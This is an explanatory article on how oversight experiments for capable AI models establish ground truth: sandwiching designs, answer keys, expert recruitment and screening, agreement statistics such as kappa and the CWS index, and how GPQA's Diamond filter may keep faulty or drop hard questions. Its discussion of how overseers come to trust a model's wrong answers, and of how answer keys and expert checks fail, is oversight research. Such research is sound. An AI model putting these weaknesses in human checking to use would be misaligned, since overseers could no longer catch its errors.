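# Ground truth and expert validation in AI oversight experiments

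## What the expert side of an oversight experiment is for

In an oversight experiment, a person or a weak AI model, called the overseer, decides whether to accept a more capable model's work, and an experimenter counts how often that decision was right. An assisted overseer judges with an AI model's help, for example by questioning it. Researchers run these experiments because developers steer current models partly by having people judge their output, and people judge poorly when the work is beyond them. The wider problem of supervising systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

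The experimenter has to know the right answers to count right decisions, and the overseer's own confidence is a poor guide to them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes a conversation that shows the difficulty. A participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment, and asked an AI assistant about some of the possible answers one at a time. The assistant ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle the first time and at the bottom the next, but both replies favoured leaders who gave the group a say, and the participant chose "democratic". The stored answer is "authoritarian". Someone who knew no psychology could read the exchange and find the choice sensible, and without the stored answer the experimenters would have had no reason to count it as a failure.

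### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such experiments in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than its overseer but less capable than the experts who check the outcome, so the model sits between the two groups. Bowman and colleagues took up the idea when it was still untested and described the three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do the task reliably or to check a model that does it. The model has most or all of what the task requires, but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks. The experts have everything they need to oversee the work and will make an honest effort to do so.

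One example, from Cotra, is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on many outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment tests whether a group of people without medical training can get the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature at any point. The group works until its members believe they have succeeded. Clinicians examine the result only after that, to decide whether the group's belief was justified.

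The non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts wrote beforehand. This puts them where everyone would be if models came to outperform the best human specialists, with a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way of checking it. In the experiment, though, someone can still catch the mistakes before they do harm. Bowman and colleagues want the research to produce a technique so dependable that nobody needs the experts any more. Until then, a claim that an oversight method works is only as reliable as the expert tier that checked it. "Expert tier" here means human specialists or whatever an experimenter uses in their place.

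### Label, ceiling and final review

The clinicians in the example do several jobs at once, which makes the jobs easy to run together.

One purpose of the expert side is to supply labels, the answers against which the experimenter scores the overseer on each question. A label can also identify the errors in a solution. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects flawed solutions to hard problems in which domain experts have confirmed what each error is, so an experimenter can check whether an overseer found the real mistake or rejected the solution for a bad reason. Experts can also supply partial labels. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions too broad for any single specialist, where an expert who cannot pick the right option can still mark one or more options as definitely wrong.

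Expert performance also serves as a ceiling for judging assisted overseers. A score of 75% is very good if experts score 78%, but rather poor if they score 99%. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) include this comparison in their description of sandwiching, which measures a method's effect by the gap between what non-experts achieve with it and what expert supervision achieves.

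In the full procedure, the non-experts may retrain the model as well as talk to it. Afterwards, the experts also review the finished model, studying how it behaves and comparing it with a model they supervised themselves. If the method falls short, the researchers should learn how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. A set of labels can't provide all of this information, because an accuracy score counts a harmless mistake about a drug's brand name the same as a fatal error about its dose.

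### Ground truth and the reference standard

Suppose a quiz asks how many days February had in 1900, and the person who set it wrote down 29 because 1900 is divisible by four. The right answer is 28, because in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The ground truth is 28, the answer that is correct whether or not anyone has recorded it. The reference standard is 29, the recorded judgement that the experimenter uses in place of ground truth for scoring. The experimenter would therefore mark an overseer wrong for accepting a model's correct answer of 28, and right for persuading the model to change it to 29.

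Experimenters compute every accuracy figure against a reference standard, because they have the ground truth only to the extent that someone has written it down correctly. A reference standard with one stored answer per question is an answer key.

Some real question sets keep enough records to show where the stored answer might be wrong. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had freelance writers read long stories and articles and write multiple-choice questions about them. Other people then read the same texts in full, without a time limit, and answered the questions. The stored answer is the majority choice among the writer's answer and theirs, and it differs from the writer's answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions, about 4%. If each of those 274 questions has exactly one right answer, either the writer or the majority was wrong on each. Siding with the majority is reasonable,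 but the stored answer could still be wrong, because the writer may have understood a subtle question that most readers did not.

### An experiment with no experts in it

Bowman and colleagues recruited no experts. They call this relaxation "Labels in Place of Experts", and it applies to tasks that already have a trustworthy test set, such as multiple-choice questions. The experimenter drops the expert role and measures success by the score. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that without experts it is harder to measure the best performance an expert could have got out of the model. A further relaxation removed the final review. Participants could only talk to the model and could not retrain it, so there was no new model to examine at the end.

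The questions came from two existing collections. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, MMLU, which has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them from free online sources, including practice papers for the United States medical licensing examination. The authority behind an MMLU answer is therefore usually whoever wrote the practice paper. The second collection was QuALITY, whose stories each take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes per question, so that participants had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

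Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied ten participants, five for each collection. They answered 100 questions in conversation with a 52-billion-parameter chat model, then a separate 100 without it. They could ask the model anything, and could restart the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. They stated their confidence in each answer. On MMLU they averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, whose best score by itself was 65.6%. On timed QuALITY they averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, whose best score by itself was 66.9%.

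Bowman and colleagues include a row for human experts alongside these results, with 90.0% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY, and note that both figures are published estimates. The two estimates have very different origins.

The MMLU figure for expert accuracy is a conjecture. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile for the exams where they could find it (about 87% for the medical licensing exam), made what they call an educated guess for the rest, and arrived at 89.8%. Nobody had given the collection to a panel of specialists. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the figure "hypothesized performance", but it affects how good their result looks. The uplift on MMLU, meaning assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy, is 18.2 points. That closes 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts if experts would score 90%, 65% if they would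 score 85%, and 48% if they would score 95%.

The QuALITY figure of 93.5% measures how often two panels of careful readers agree. Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions, then compared the majority answer with the stored answer, which came from a similar vote. The annotators were not specialists. Their advantage over the participants in the oversight experiment was that they had time to read the story. In the remaining 6.5% of cases, either the new panel or the stored answer may be wrong. If the stored answer is wrong, an overseer who never made a mistake would still score below 100%.

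Bowman and colleagues mostly trusted the stored answers. They noticed recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots and used a version in which its maintainers had fixed the most systematic ones. Auditors later found wrong answers in MMLU too.

Bowman and colleagues also used the answer key to decide who counted as a non-expert. In each group, one participant did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. They left both out of the results because sandwiching requires participants who lack something that the model can supply. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. The unaided score also depends heavily on recruitment. The crowd workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MMLU scored 34.5%, about 23 points below the four participants whom Bowman and colleagues kept.

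Participants also saw the stored answer after every question. This feedback let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but it seems to have done little for their scores, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Its larger drawback is that it made the experiment less realistic. An overseer without an answer key has to decide alone when a method is reliable enough to use, and Bowman and colleagues name that decision as one of the difficulties sandwiching is meant to test.

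An experimenter with only an answer key can score the overseer's conclusion but learns nothing about how the overseer reached it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the MMLU conversations and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that part of the gain may come from participants answering the questions they knew and taking the model's word on the rest. A person who does this can beat both the model and their own unaided score without detecting a single false claim. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, and would do worse on those anyway.

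In the follow-up experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, where few would have knowledge of their own to contribute. Participants assisted by the model scored 71%, below the 75% that the model scored alone. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. The answer key counts all 72 as successes of oversight. The researchers had to read the transcripts to identify the 40 in which participants had caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together from what they got it to say. In another 20, the model had simply given the correct answer this time, and a few more were accidents, such as a participant apparently entering the opposite of what they meant.

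### Where a reference standard comes from

Experimenters have five main sources of ground truth. They can ask specialists to write or check the answers. They can use whatever answer several people agree on, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends for subjective judgements, while one careful annotator may be enough for objective facts. They can build the answer into the task, for instance by planting an error in a piece of work so that they know where it is. For code, they can run tests and count a program as correct if it passes. Finally, they can use a stronger or better-informed AI model in place of the expert. Zhou and colleagues did this for most of their scoring, with one model writing the target document and another judging how much of it the overseer's version had captured.

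## Who counts as an expert, and how that is checked

Experimenters who rely on specialists for ground truth usually have to choose them before seeing any of their work. They may judge expertise by credentials, years on the job, reputation among other experts, or performance on the task itself, but with each of these criteria they sometimes choose the wrong person.

### Credentials, experience and reputation

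A credential is easy to check, but it usually covers far more ground than the question at hand. A physicist with a doctorate in solid-state physics may know little more about particle physics than a good undergraduate, but a recruiter who asks only for a physics doctorate will give that person questions on both. Matching people to their own field helps only up to a point. In GPQA, a collection of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts answered each other's questions within a field and chose the answer recorded as correct only 65% of the time, partly because of their own slips. Some people also hold a credential or a post without the competence that should go with it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls them "reputational experts", according to The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Society*.

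Credentials still predict accuracy in some tasks. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* compared how well groups of health workers recognised skin damaged by moisture around a wound. Those with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, and those with little work experience 73.1%. Only formal qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, while years of work and having a job focused on wound care did not.

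Experience improves judgement mainly where people find out whether they were right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) point out in *Expert Status and Performance* that weather forecasters learn within days whether each forecast was correct. An emergency doctor who sends patients home and never hears how they fared can repeat the same mistake for twenty years. A recruiter who requires twenty years' experience would choose this doctor over a more accurate one with five. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

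Burgman and colleagues tested whether experts can tell which of their peers will be accurate, in six workshops with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, on how well they would answer factual questions about the subject of the meeting. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from colleagues, although in some workshops most participants were strangers who had only a one-minute introduction to go on. Participants then answered five to ten questions with known answers, first alone and again after seeing and in most cases discussing each other's estimates. Reputation among peers did not correlate statistically significantly with accuracy in any workshop, in either round.

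The workshops were small, so a weak relationship could easily have gone undetected. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the more highly regarded experts were somewhat closer to the truth. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in both rounds. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but much less than the experts' agreement about each other would suggest.

Peers can also agree on who the experts are in a field where nobody performs well. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, and perhaps even eloquent, but has no link to performance. Other astrologers could still admire the reasoning and recommend that astrologer.

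Other attempts to predict accuracy from a CV have had mixed results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions for a study of natural resource management. Title, age, affiliation and past experience giving expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef made no clear difference to their performance. But those who had published at least one technical report or paper were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

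### Measuring performance, and who wrote the test

An alternative is to give candidates some of the work and keep the ones who do it well, but a short test will let some unqualified people pass by luck. If a quiz has ten yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is eight, someone who guesses every answer passes about 5.5% of the time, so a project that tests 200 guessers will hire about eleven of them. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, a guesser's chance of passing falls to about one in eleven thousand.

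A longer quiz doesn't identify experts any better if it tests the wrong knowledge. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether other researchers could reproduce published findings. Their scores on an earlier quiz did not convincingly predict their accuracy, though the questions about statistical concepts looked more useful than those about research on research. Scores on a numeracy test correlated moderately with accuracy. Education, publications and experience showed no detectable relationship with it.

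The answer key to a quiz that tests expertise can itself be wrong. A doctor who follows a guideline revised last month will lose marks on a question written under the old one, and will look less expert than a colleague who still follows the old guideline. To check the key, the experimenter has to ask an expert, which requires already knowing how to recognise one. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, concede that some circular reasoning of this kind seems unavoidable in the early stages of research. The problem doesn't arise when the answer can be checked without expert opinion, as a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. There is no such check for the grade an instructor gives an essay or the sentence a magistrate imposes.

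### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a way of assessing judges without any key in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They treated a judge as a kind of measuring instrument. A good thermometer gives different readings for different temperatures, and the same reading when the temperature is the same. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines these two properties in one ratio:

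CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's ratings vary between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the judge sees the same case again. Both measures are needed because a judge who gives every case the same rating is perfectly consistent, but the ratings are useless for telling cases apart.

Suppose three doctors each rate the same three patients for severity on a ten-point scale, and rate them again a few weeks later. The true severities are 2, 5 and 8, but whoever calculates the index doesn't know that.

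| Doctor | Mild case (2) | Moderate case (5) | Severe case (8) | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| C | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Doctor A's average ratings for the three patients are 2, 5 and 8, and the overall average is 5. The squared distances from the overall average are 9, 0 and 9, which sum to 18. Multiplying this by 2, the number of ratings per patient, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of patients, gives a discrimination of 18. Each of the six ratings lies one point from that patient's average, so those squared distances sum to 6. Dividing by 3, because each of the three patients has one repeat rating, gives an inconsistency of 2. The index is 18 ÷ 2 = 9, which is the F-ratio from an analysis of variance.

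The index correctly puts Doctor A far above Doctor B, whose two ratings of the same patient differ more than the ratings of different patients do. But Doctor C, who has the scale backwards and would treat the mild case first, scores exactly as well as Doctor A. Real judges rarely make this mistake. They are more likely to respond consistently to something irrelevant, such as a grader who always gives longer answers higher marks. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can score well on the index, and describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

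They also tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. Rankings by CWS correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. Rankings by closeness to the group's average response had higher correlations with accuracy, at 0.70 and 0.89. An experimenter who has several judges but no answer key therefore seems better off ranking them by closeness to the group average than by CWS, at least where most of them do the task reasonably well.

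Results from a less tidy task are harder to interpret. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in a series of weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. The index may have missed a skill that pilots have, or flight experience may not teach people to judge weather. Deciding between these explanations would require independent knowledge of who judges weather risk well, which the index was supposed to make unnecessary.

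Showing experts the same case twice is still an easy way to catch unreliable ones. Even specialists can be very inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, an abnormality that is hard to classify, and repeated their earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

### How projects recruit and screen

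GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, excluding the lead researcher's salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time: half an hour to write it, a quarter of an hour for each of two expert validators, who tested it by answering or reviewing it, and twenty minutes for each of three skilled non-experts who tried to answer it. At that rate a question costs about $200, and more time per question would quickly raise the total to several hundred thousand dollars.

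Experts are hard to recruit even when they are paid, because those who know a field best mostly have good jobs already and aren't looking for extra income. A project therefore has to appeal to their interest in the work. The people who sign up may differ from the specialists the experimenter would ideally have chosen.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* advises researchers on recruiting people to check an automated tool's verdicts on records of AI behaviour. It recommends finding experts through specialist platforms, such as Sermo for doctors and Respondent for lawyers, or by approaching them directly, and finding general annotators through crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific. Ideally, the raters should not see the verdicts they are checking or know what result the researcher expects. Researchers who label material themselves should put it in random order. These precautions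 matter as much as the choice of people, because an expert who has seen the tool's verdict can no longer check it independently.

OpenAI assembled two of the larger expert panels. For HealthBench (2025), a test of how AI models respond in conversations about health, it worked with 262 physicians from 26 specialties who between them had practised in 60 countries, according to the National Law Review. The physicians helped define the criteria and wrote rubrics, which are lists of what a good response should do. Then 186 of them judged whether particular responses met particular criteria.

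Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is one response judged against one criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases.

Choosing the physicians more strictly would probably not have helped much. Differences in physicians' leniency explain only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. The cases themselves made more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases where a separate panel had found no uncertainty. Even this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation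 in disagreement. Graders who closely resemble each other may also still share the same mistakes.

Professionals from 44 occupations contributed 1,320 tasks to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), based on their own work. They needed at least four years in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also needed a record of professional recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These rules combined experience, reputation and a measure of performance, which is sensible when each is unreliable alone. At least three people reviewed every task, and the average was five.

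Professionals in the relevant occupation graded the results on 220 of the tasks by ranking pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between two pieces at random. Patwardhan and colleagues also showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of their ratings, these experts considered the model's work better.

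### What the pay rewards

A fixed fee per item rewards speed. A validator paid $25 per question makes $100 an hour by spending fifteen minutes on each and $300 an hour by spending five. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but the project then pays for slow work as well as careful work.

Bonuses for correct answers can motivate people to work hard. GPQA's non-experts spent over 35 minutes on each question on average, partly out of interest and partly because the project offered large bonuses. For expert validators, such bonuses have a drawback. An answer counts as correct if it matches the stored one, so a validator who suspects that the question writer made a mistake earns more by guessing the intended answer than by giving the true one. The intended answer is sometimes easy to guess. One GPQA question in quantum physics contained a wrong coefficient, and a physicist who examined it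 after publication could still tell which option was intended. Paying validators separately for each confirmed flaw would give them a reason to report such mistakes.

Offering prizes for hard questions can increase the proportion with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very difficult academic questions, used prizes to attract contributors. If "hard" means that current models get the question wrong, a question with a wrong key is very likely to qualify. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and a model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. The model fails 190 of the 950 sound questions. It also appears to fail all 50 of the others, assuming its answer never matches the wrong key. Of the 240 questions that qualify as hard, 21% have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions. This can happen without cheating, although a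 prize gives contributors little reason to double-check a question that the model appears to have failed.

### What researchers should report about their experts

A description of expert validation should include at least the experts' fields and subfields, their seniority, and how many worked in each field, because readers learn very little from "domain experts checked the answers." *LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical knowledge, gives this kind of breakdown for its 239 physicians. Readers can see that 63 were general internists or geriatricians and only three were endocrinologists, so they can put less trust in the endocrinology questions. Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench records that identify physicians only by anonymous codes. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and could run only a weak test of whether specialists disagree less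 within their own field.

Seniority is worth reporting separately for each group of graders. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a collection of Chinese medical cases, had one group of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and another of 45, all attending physicians or more senior. Each group graded responses from the same number of model runs and cases, so the verdicts of mostly junior doctors could be compared with those of senior ones.

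Readers also need to know whether the same people wrote and tested the standard. Nine people developed *RubricsTree* (2026), a set of criteria for judging AI health advice, and six measured how well experts agreed when applying it. The paper calls the panels "mostly disjoint", and its description suggests that the same experienced physician sat on both. Because the paper lists the members' roles, readers can notice the overlap and decide how much it matters.

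A paper should describe the selection process in the same detail, including where the experts came from, how many applicants failed the screening, who wrote the screening test, and how the pay worked. It should also describe the working conditions, including how long the experts spent on each item, whether they could see the stored answer or a model's answer, and whether anyone judged the same item twice.

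An agreement rate means little unless readers know how the experts checked the labels. In *LiveClin*, one physician labelled each question and another inspected the label, and they repeated the process whenever they disagreed. They settled 91.4% of the cases in the first round, which *LiveClin* interprets as a sign of high agreement. But the inspector was reviewing a colleague's answer, and may have accepted some labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

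## Agreement between experts, and what filtering by it leaves out

Experimenters usually trust an answer more when two experts give it, and some discard questions on which experts differ. Whether they should depends on why the experts agreed.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Some of it is luck. If two reviewers each accept 90% of questions without reading them, both will accept 81% and both will reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

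kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The physicians who graded HealthBench agreed on 77.5% of cases and would have agreed on about 65% by chance, so their kappa is about 0.36.

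Kappa can be low even when judges rarely differ. Suppose two doctors each diagnose a disease in 5% of patients and agree on 92% of patients. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, because both call nearly everyone healthy, so their kappa is only 0.16. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because when one doctor diagnoses the disease, the other agrees only one time in five.

In *WirelessMathBench-XL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained almost the same kappa from judges who disagreed far more often. They used AI models to turn equations from wireless communications papers into mathematics problems and to remove the worst problems. Five specialists, all doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, then scored the remaining candidates from 1 to 5, with 3 as the threshold for inclusion. Of the 5,205 candidates in their records, 4,027 (77.4%) reached the published collection.

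Reviewers picking problems at random could have produced that acceptance rate, so it doesn't show that the specialists could tell good problems from bad ones. When two of them scored the same problem, they agreed on whether to include it only 64.1% of the time. They favoured inclusion in 69.2% of their scores, and two people voting at random at that rate would agree on 57.4% of problems. These figures give a kappa of about 0.16, and Li and colleagues report 0.164, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.124 to 0.205. Fewer than half of the candidates had scores from two people, so most had no second opinion to compare.

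The low kappa doesn't show that the answer key is bad, because the specialists were rating more than correctness. The stored equations come from the source papers. A problem could get a 2 for being too trivial or too vague, and 45.2% of the disagreements about inclusion were between a 2 and a 3. Two specialists could agree that an equation was right but disagree about whether it was worth asking for. Li and colleagues present the scores as a record of how they screened the problems and don't claim that the ratings are reliable. An experimenter would have to ask reviewers separately whether the stored answers are right.

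### When experts agree on a wrong answer

When experts agree more often, the answers they agree on can be less reliable. Suppose two experts independently answer questions with four options, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they agree on 52% of questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are correct. If each question instead has one tempting wrong option, which everyone who makes a mistake chooses, they agree on 58% of questions, but only 84% of those answers are correct.

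The problem is worse when experts have correlated errors, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance. This can happen because they are looking at the same inadequate evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews dental research on inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, which dentists look for on X-rays. Across the studies it covers, two readers of the same image agreed with kappas from 0.22 to 0.76. But in studies of human cadavers, readers found only 16% to 38% of the disease that researchers found by examining the tissue under a microscope.

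If a lesion doesn't show on a flat X-ray, both readers will call the tooth healthy, and a third reader probably will too. An experimenter who scores an AI model against these readers would mark it wrong if it somehow detected the lesion. Better evidence, such as a three-dimensional scan, would help more than extra readers. In one group of patients, readers of flat X-rays found only 55% of the disease visible on such a scan.

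Agreement is still useful evidence. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that "readers may all agree and also be wrong", but the study required its experts to reach complete consensus on every case. It cites findings that diagnoses made by consensus are more accurate than those made without it.

### Faulty questions and faulty experts in GPQA

GPQA looked for faulty questions by checking whether each question's two expert validators gave the same answer as its writer. After Twitter users criticised a mistake in one of the questions, David Rein, who led the project, said in a post hosted by NYU that there were probably many more.

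Validators matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty. But a validator can also get a sound question wrong, and Rein points out that even experts in the same subfield may know different things. He and his colleagues read all the validators' responses and found that in 25% of the mismatches, the validator had said they made a mistake or described how they made it. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate by about nine percentage points, to 74%.

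The adjusted figure is still only a rough guide to how many questions are sound. Some of the remaining 26% may be good questions that validators got wrong without realising it. Some of the 74% may be faulty questions on which the validator made the same mistake as the writer, or guessed what the writer had in mind.

A validator's admission of a mistake doesn't prove that the question was sound either. The question criticized on Twitter was about Kraus operators, which physicists use to describe how a quantum system changes. It referred to the Kraus operators of a state, but only a process that acts on states has them. The first validator liked the question a lot, accepted the writer's answer, admitted to "a careless mistake", and explained that a solver could have found the right option by elimination. The second validator spotted the faulty wording and suggested a correction, but the project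 revised questions only once, after the first validator's review. The faulty wording therefore stayed in, along with the wrong coefficient that a physicist noticed after publication.

A more direct way to separate faulty experts from faulty questions is to test the experts on items whose answers the experimenter already knows. *DeepFact* (2026) did this with PhD-level specialists who were checking claims in AI-written research reports. The test claims, hidden among the real ones, were either report sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error or narrow claims with explicit citations. When the researchers revealed them afterward, the specialists confirmed that they were sound tests. Mistakes on these claims can therefore be attributed to the expert with some confidence. However, the error rate on them may understate how often experts err on the rest of the material, since a narrow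 claim with a clear citation is relatively easy to check.

### The Diamond subset

Most developers who test models on GPQA use a subset called Diamond. A question could enter Diamond if both validators matched the writer's answer, or if one matched it and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* also lists the condition that at most one of the three skilled non-experts answered correctly.

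Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer. The share would be 100% if no validator ever chose the writer's answer for a wrong reason. He suspects that such matches are rare, but acknowledges that he hasn't measured how often they occur. The only way he could think of to do so was to have writers and validators discuss every question together.

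Later evidence points towards the upper end of Rein's range. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for suspect answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 AI models. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often because they converge on a different option, the key may be wrong. This happened on 6 of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis (3.6%). They did not confirm that these keys were wrong. They considered GPQA hard to adjudicate without specialists, and treated its keys as correct when measuring their method's accuracy. The method would also miss a wrong key if strong models chose the same wrong answer as the key.

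The scores of the best models provide another check. According to Vals AI, the highest score on Diamond as of 1 September 2026 was 95.45%. If 26% of the questions were faulty, a model with that score would have matched the key on more than 80% of the faulty ones, even if it answered every sound question correctly. This is possible if most of the faults are like the one in the Kraus question, where a solver can still work out the intended answer, or if the model saw the answers during training. But it seems unlikely that a quarter of the key's answers are wrong.

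### The arithmetic of an agreement filter

Diamond's selection rule is a relaxed form of an agreement filter, which keeps only questions on which experts gave the same answer. A simple model shows how well a strict filter works. Let v be the share of questions that are valid, meaning that they have one right answer and the key records it. An expert matches the key with probability p on a valid question and g on an invalid one. If two experts answer independently and the filter requires both to match the key, a share vp² of all the questions is valid and passes, and a share (1−v)g² is invalid and passes. The valid share of the filtered set is therefore:

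vp² ÷ (vp² + (1−v)g²)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 questions, of which 740 are valid. In the first case, experts match an invalid key only as often as they would by guessing among four options. In the second, they are less accurate on valid questions but match half of the invalid keys, perhaps because they share the writer's misconceptions or can tell which answer the writer intended. The values of p and g are illustrative, not measurements of GPQA's validators, and v = 0.74 is taken from Rein's adjusted agreement figure.

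| | Invalid keys matched by luck (p = 0.80, g = 0.25) | Invalid keys easy to predict (p = 0.70, g = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which a single expert matches the key | 657 | 648 |
| Valid questions kept, out of 740 | 474 | 363 |
| Invalid questions kept, out of 260 | 16 | 65 |
| Valid share of the filtered set | 97% | 85% |
| Share of valid questions lost | 36% | 51% |

A single expert matches the key about 65% of the time in both cases, as GPQA's validators did. An experimenter who knows only this figure can't tell whether 3% or 15% of the filtered questions are invalid. In both cases, the filter also discards more valid questions than invalid ones. It removes 266 valid and 244 invalid questions when experts match invalid keys by luck, and 377 valid and 195 invalid questions when those keys are easy to predict.

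The calculation assumes that the experts' answers are independent, which is optimistic if they learned from the same textbooks. Suppose that invalid keys are easy to predict, as in the right-hand column, but every misconception that leads one expert to match an invalid key leads the other to match it too. The second expert then catches none of the invalid questions that the first one missed, so 130 of them pass instead of 65. The valid share of the filtered set falls to 74%, the same as before filtering, even though the filter has removed half the valid questions.

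### Which valid questions disappear

The table treats all valid questions as equally difficult. In practice, difficulty varies, and an agreement filter removes mostly hard questions. Suppose a set contains 100 easy valid questions, which an expert gets right 95% of the time, and 100 hard valid questions, which an expert gets right 45% of the time. Average expert accuracy is 70%, the same as in the right-hand column of the table. If the filter keeps only questions that two experts independently get right, about 90 of the easy questions remain but only about 20 of the hard ones.

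Removing questions on which experts disagree is a serious loss for an oversight experiment. If a method of assistance fails mainly on those questions, the filter will remove much of the evidence of failure before the experiment begins. Choosing whole tasks because their answers are easy to check can have a similar effect.

Filtering by expert agreement can remove a question that needs no difficult reasoning, simply because it depends on something few people know. Suppose three in ten specialists in a field know the answer to a question with four options, and the others guess. Each validator then has a 47.5% chance of matching the answer key, and two independent validators have only a 23% chance of both matching it. The question could still be sound, and even easy for anyone who has worked on that exact problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) deliberately included questions drawn from contributors'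 own research experience, which probably accounts for part of the 15.4% expert disagreement rate it estimates for its public questions. A strict agreement filter would remove many of the questions the benchmark was meant to collect.

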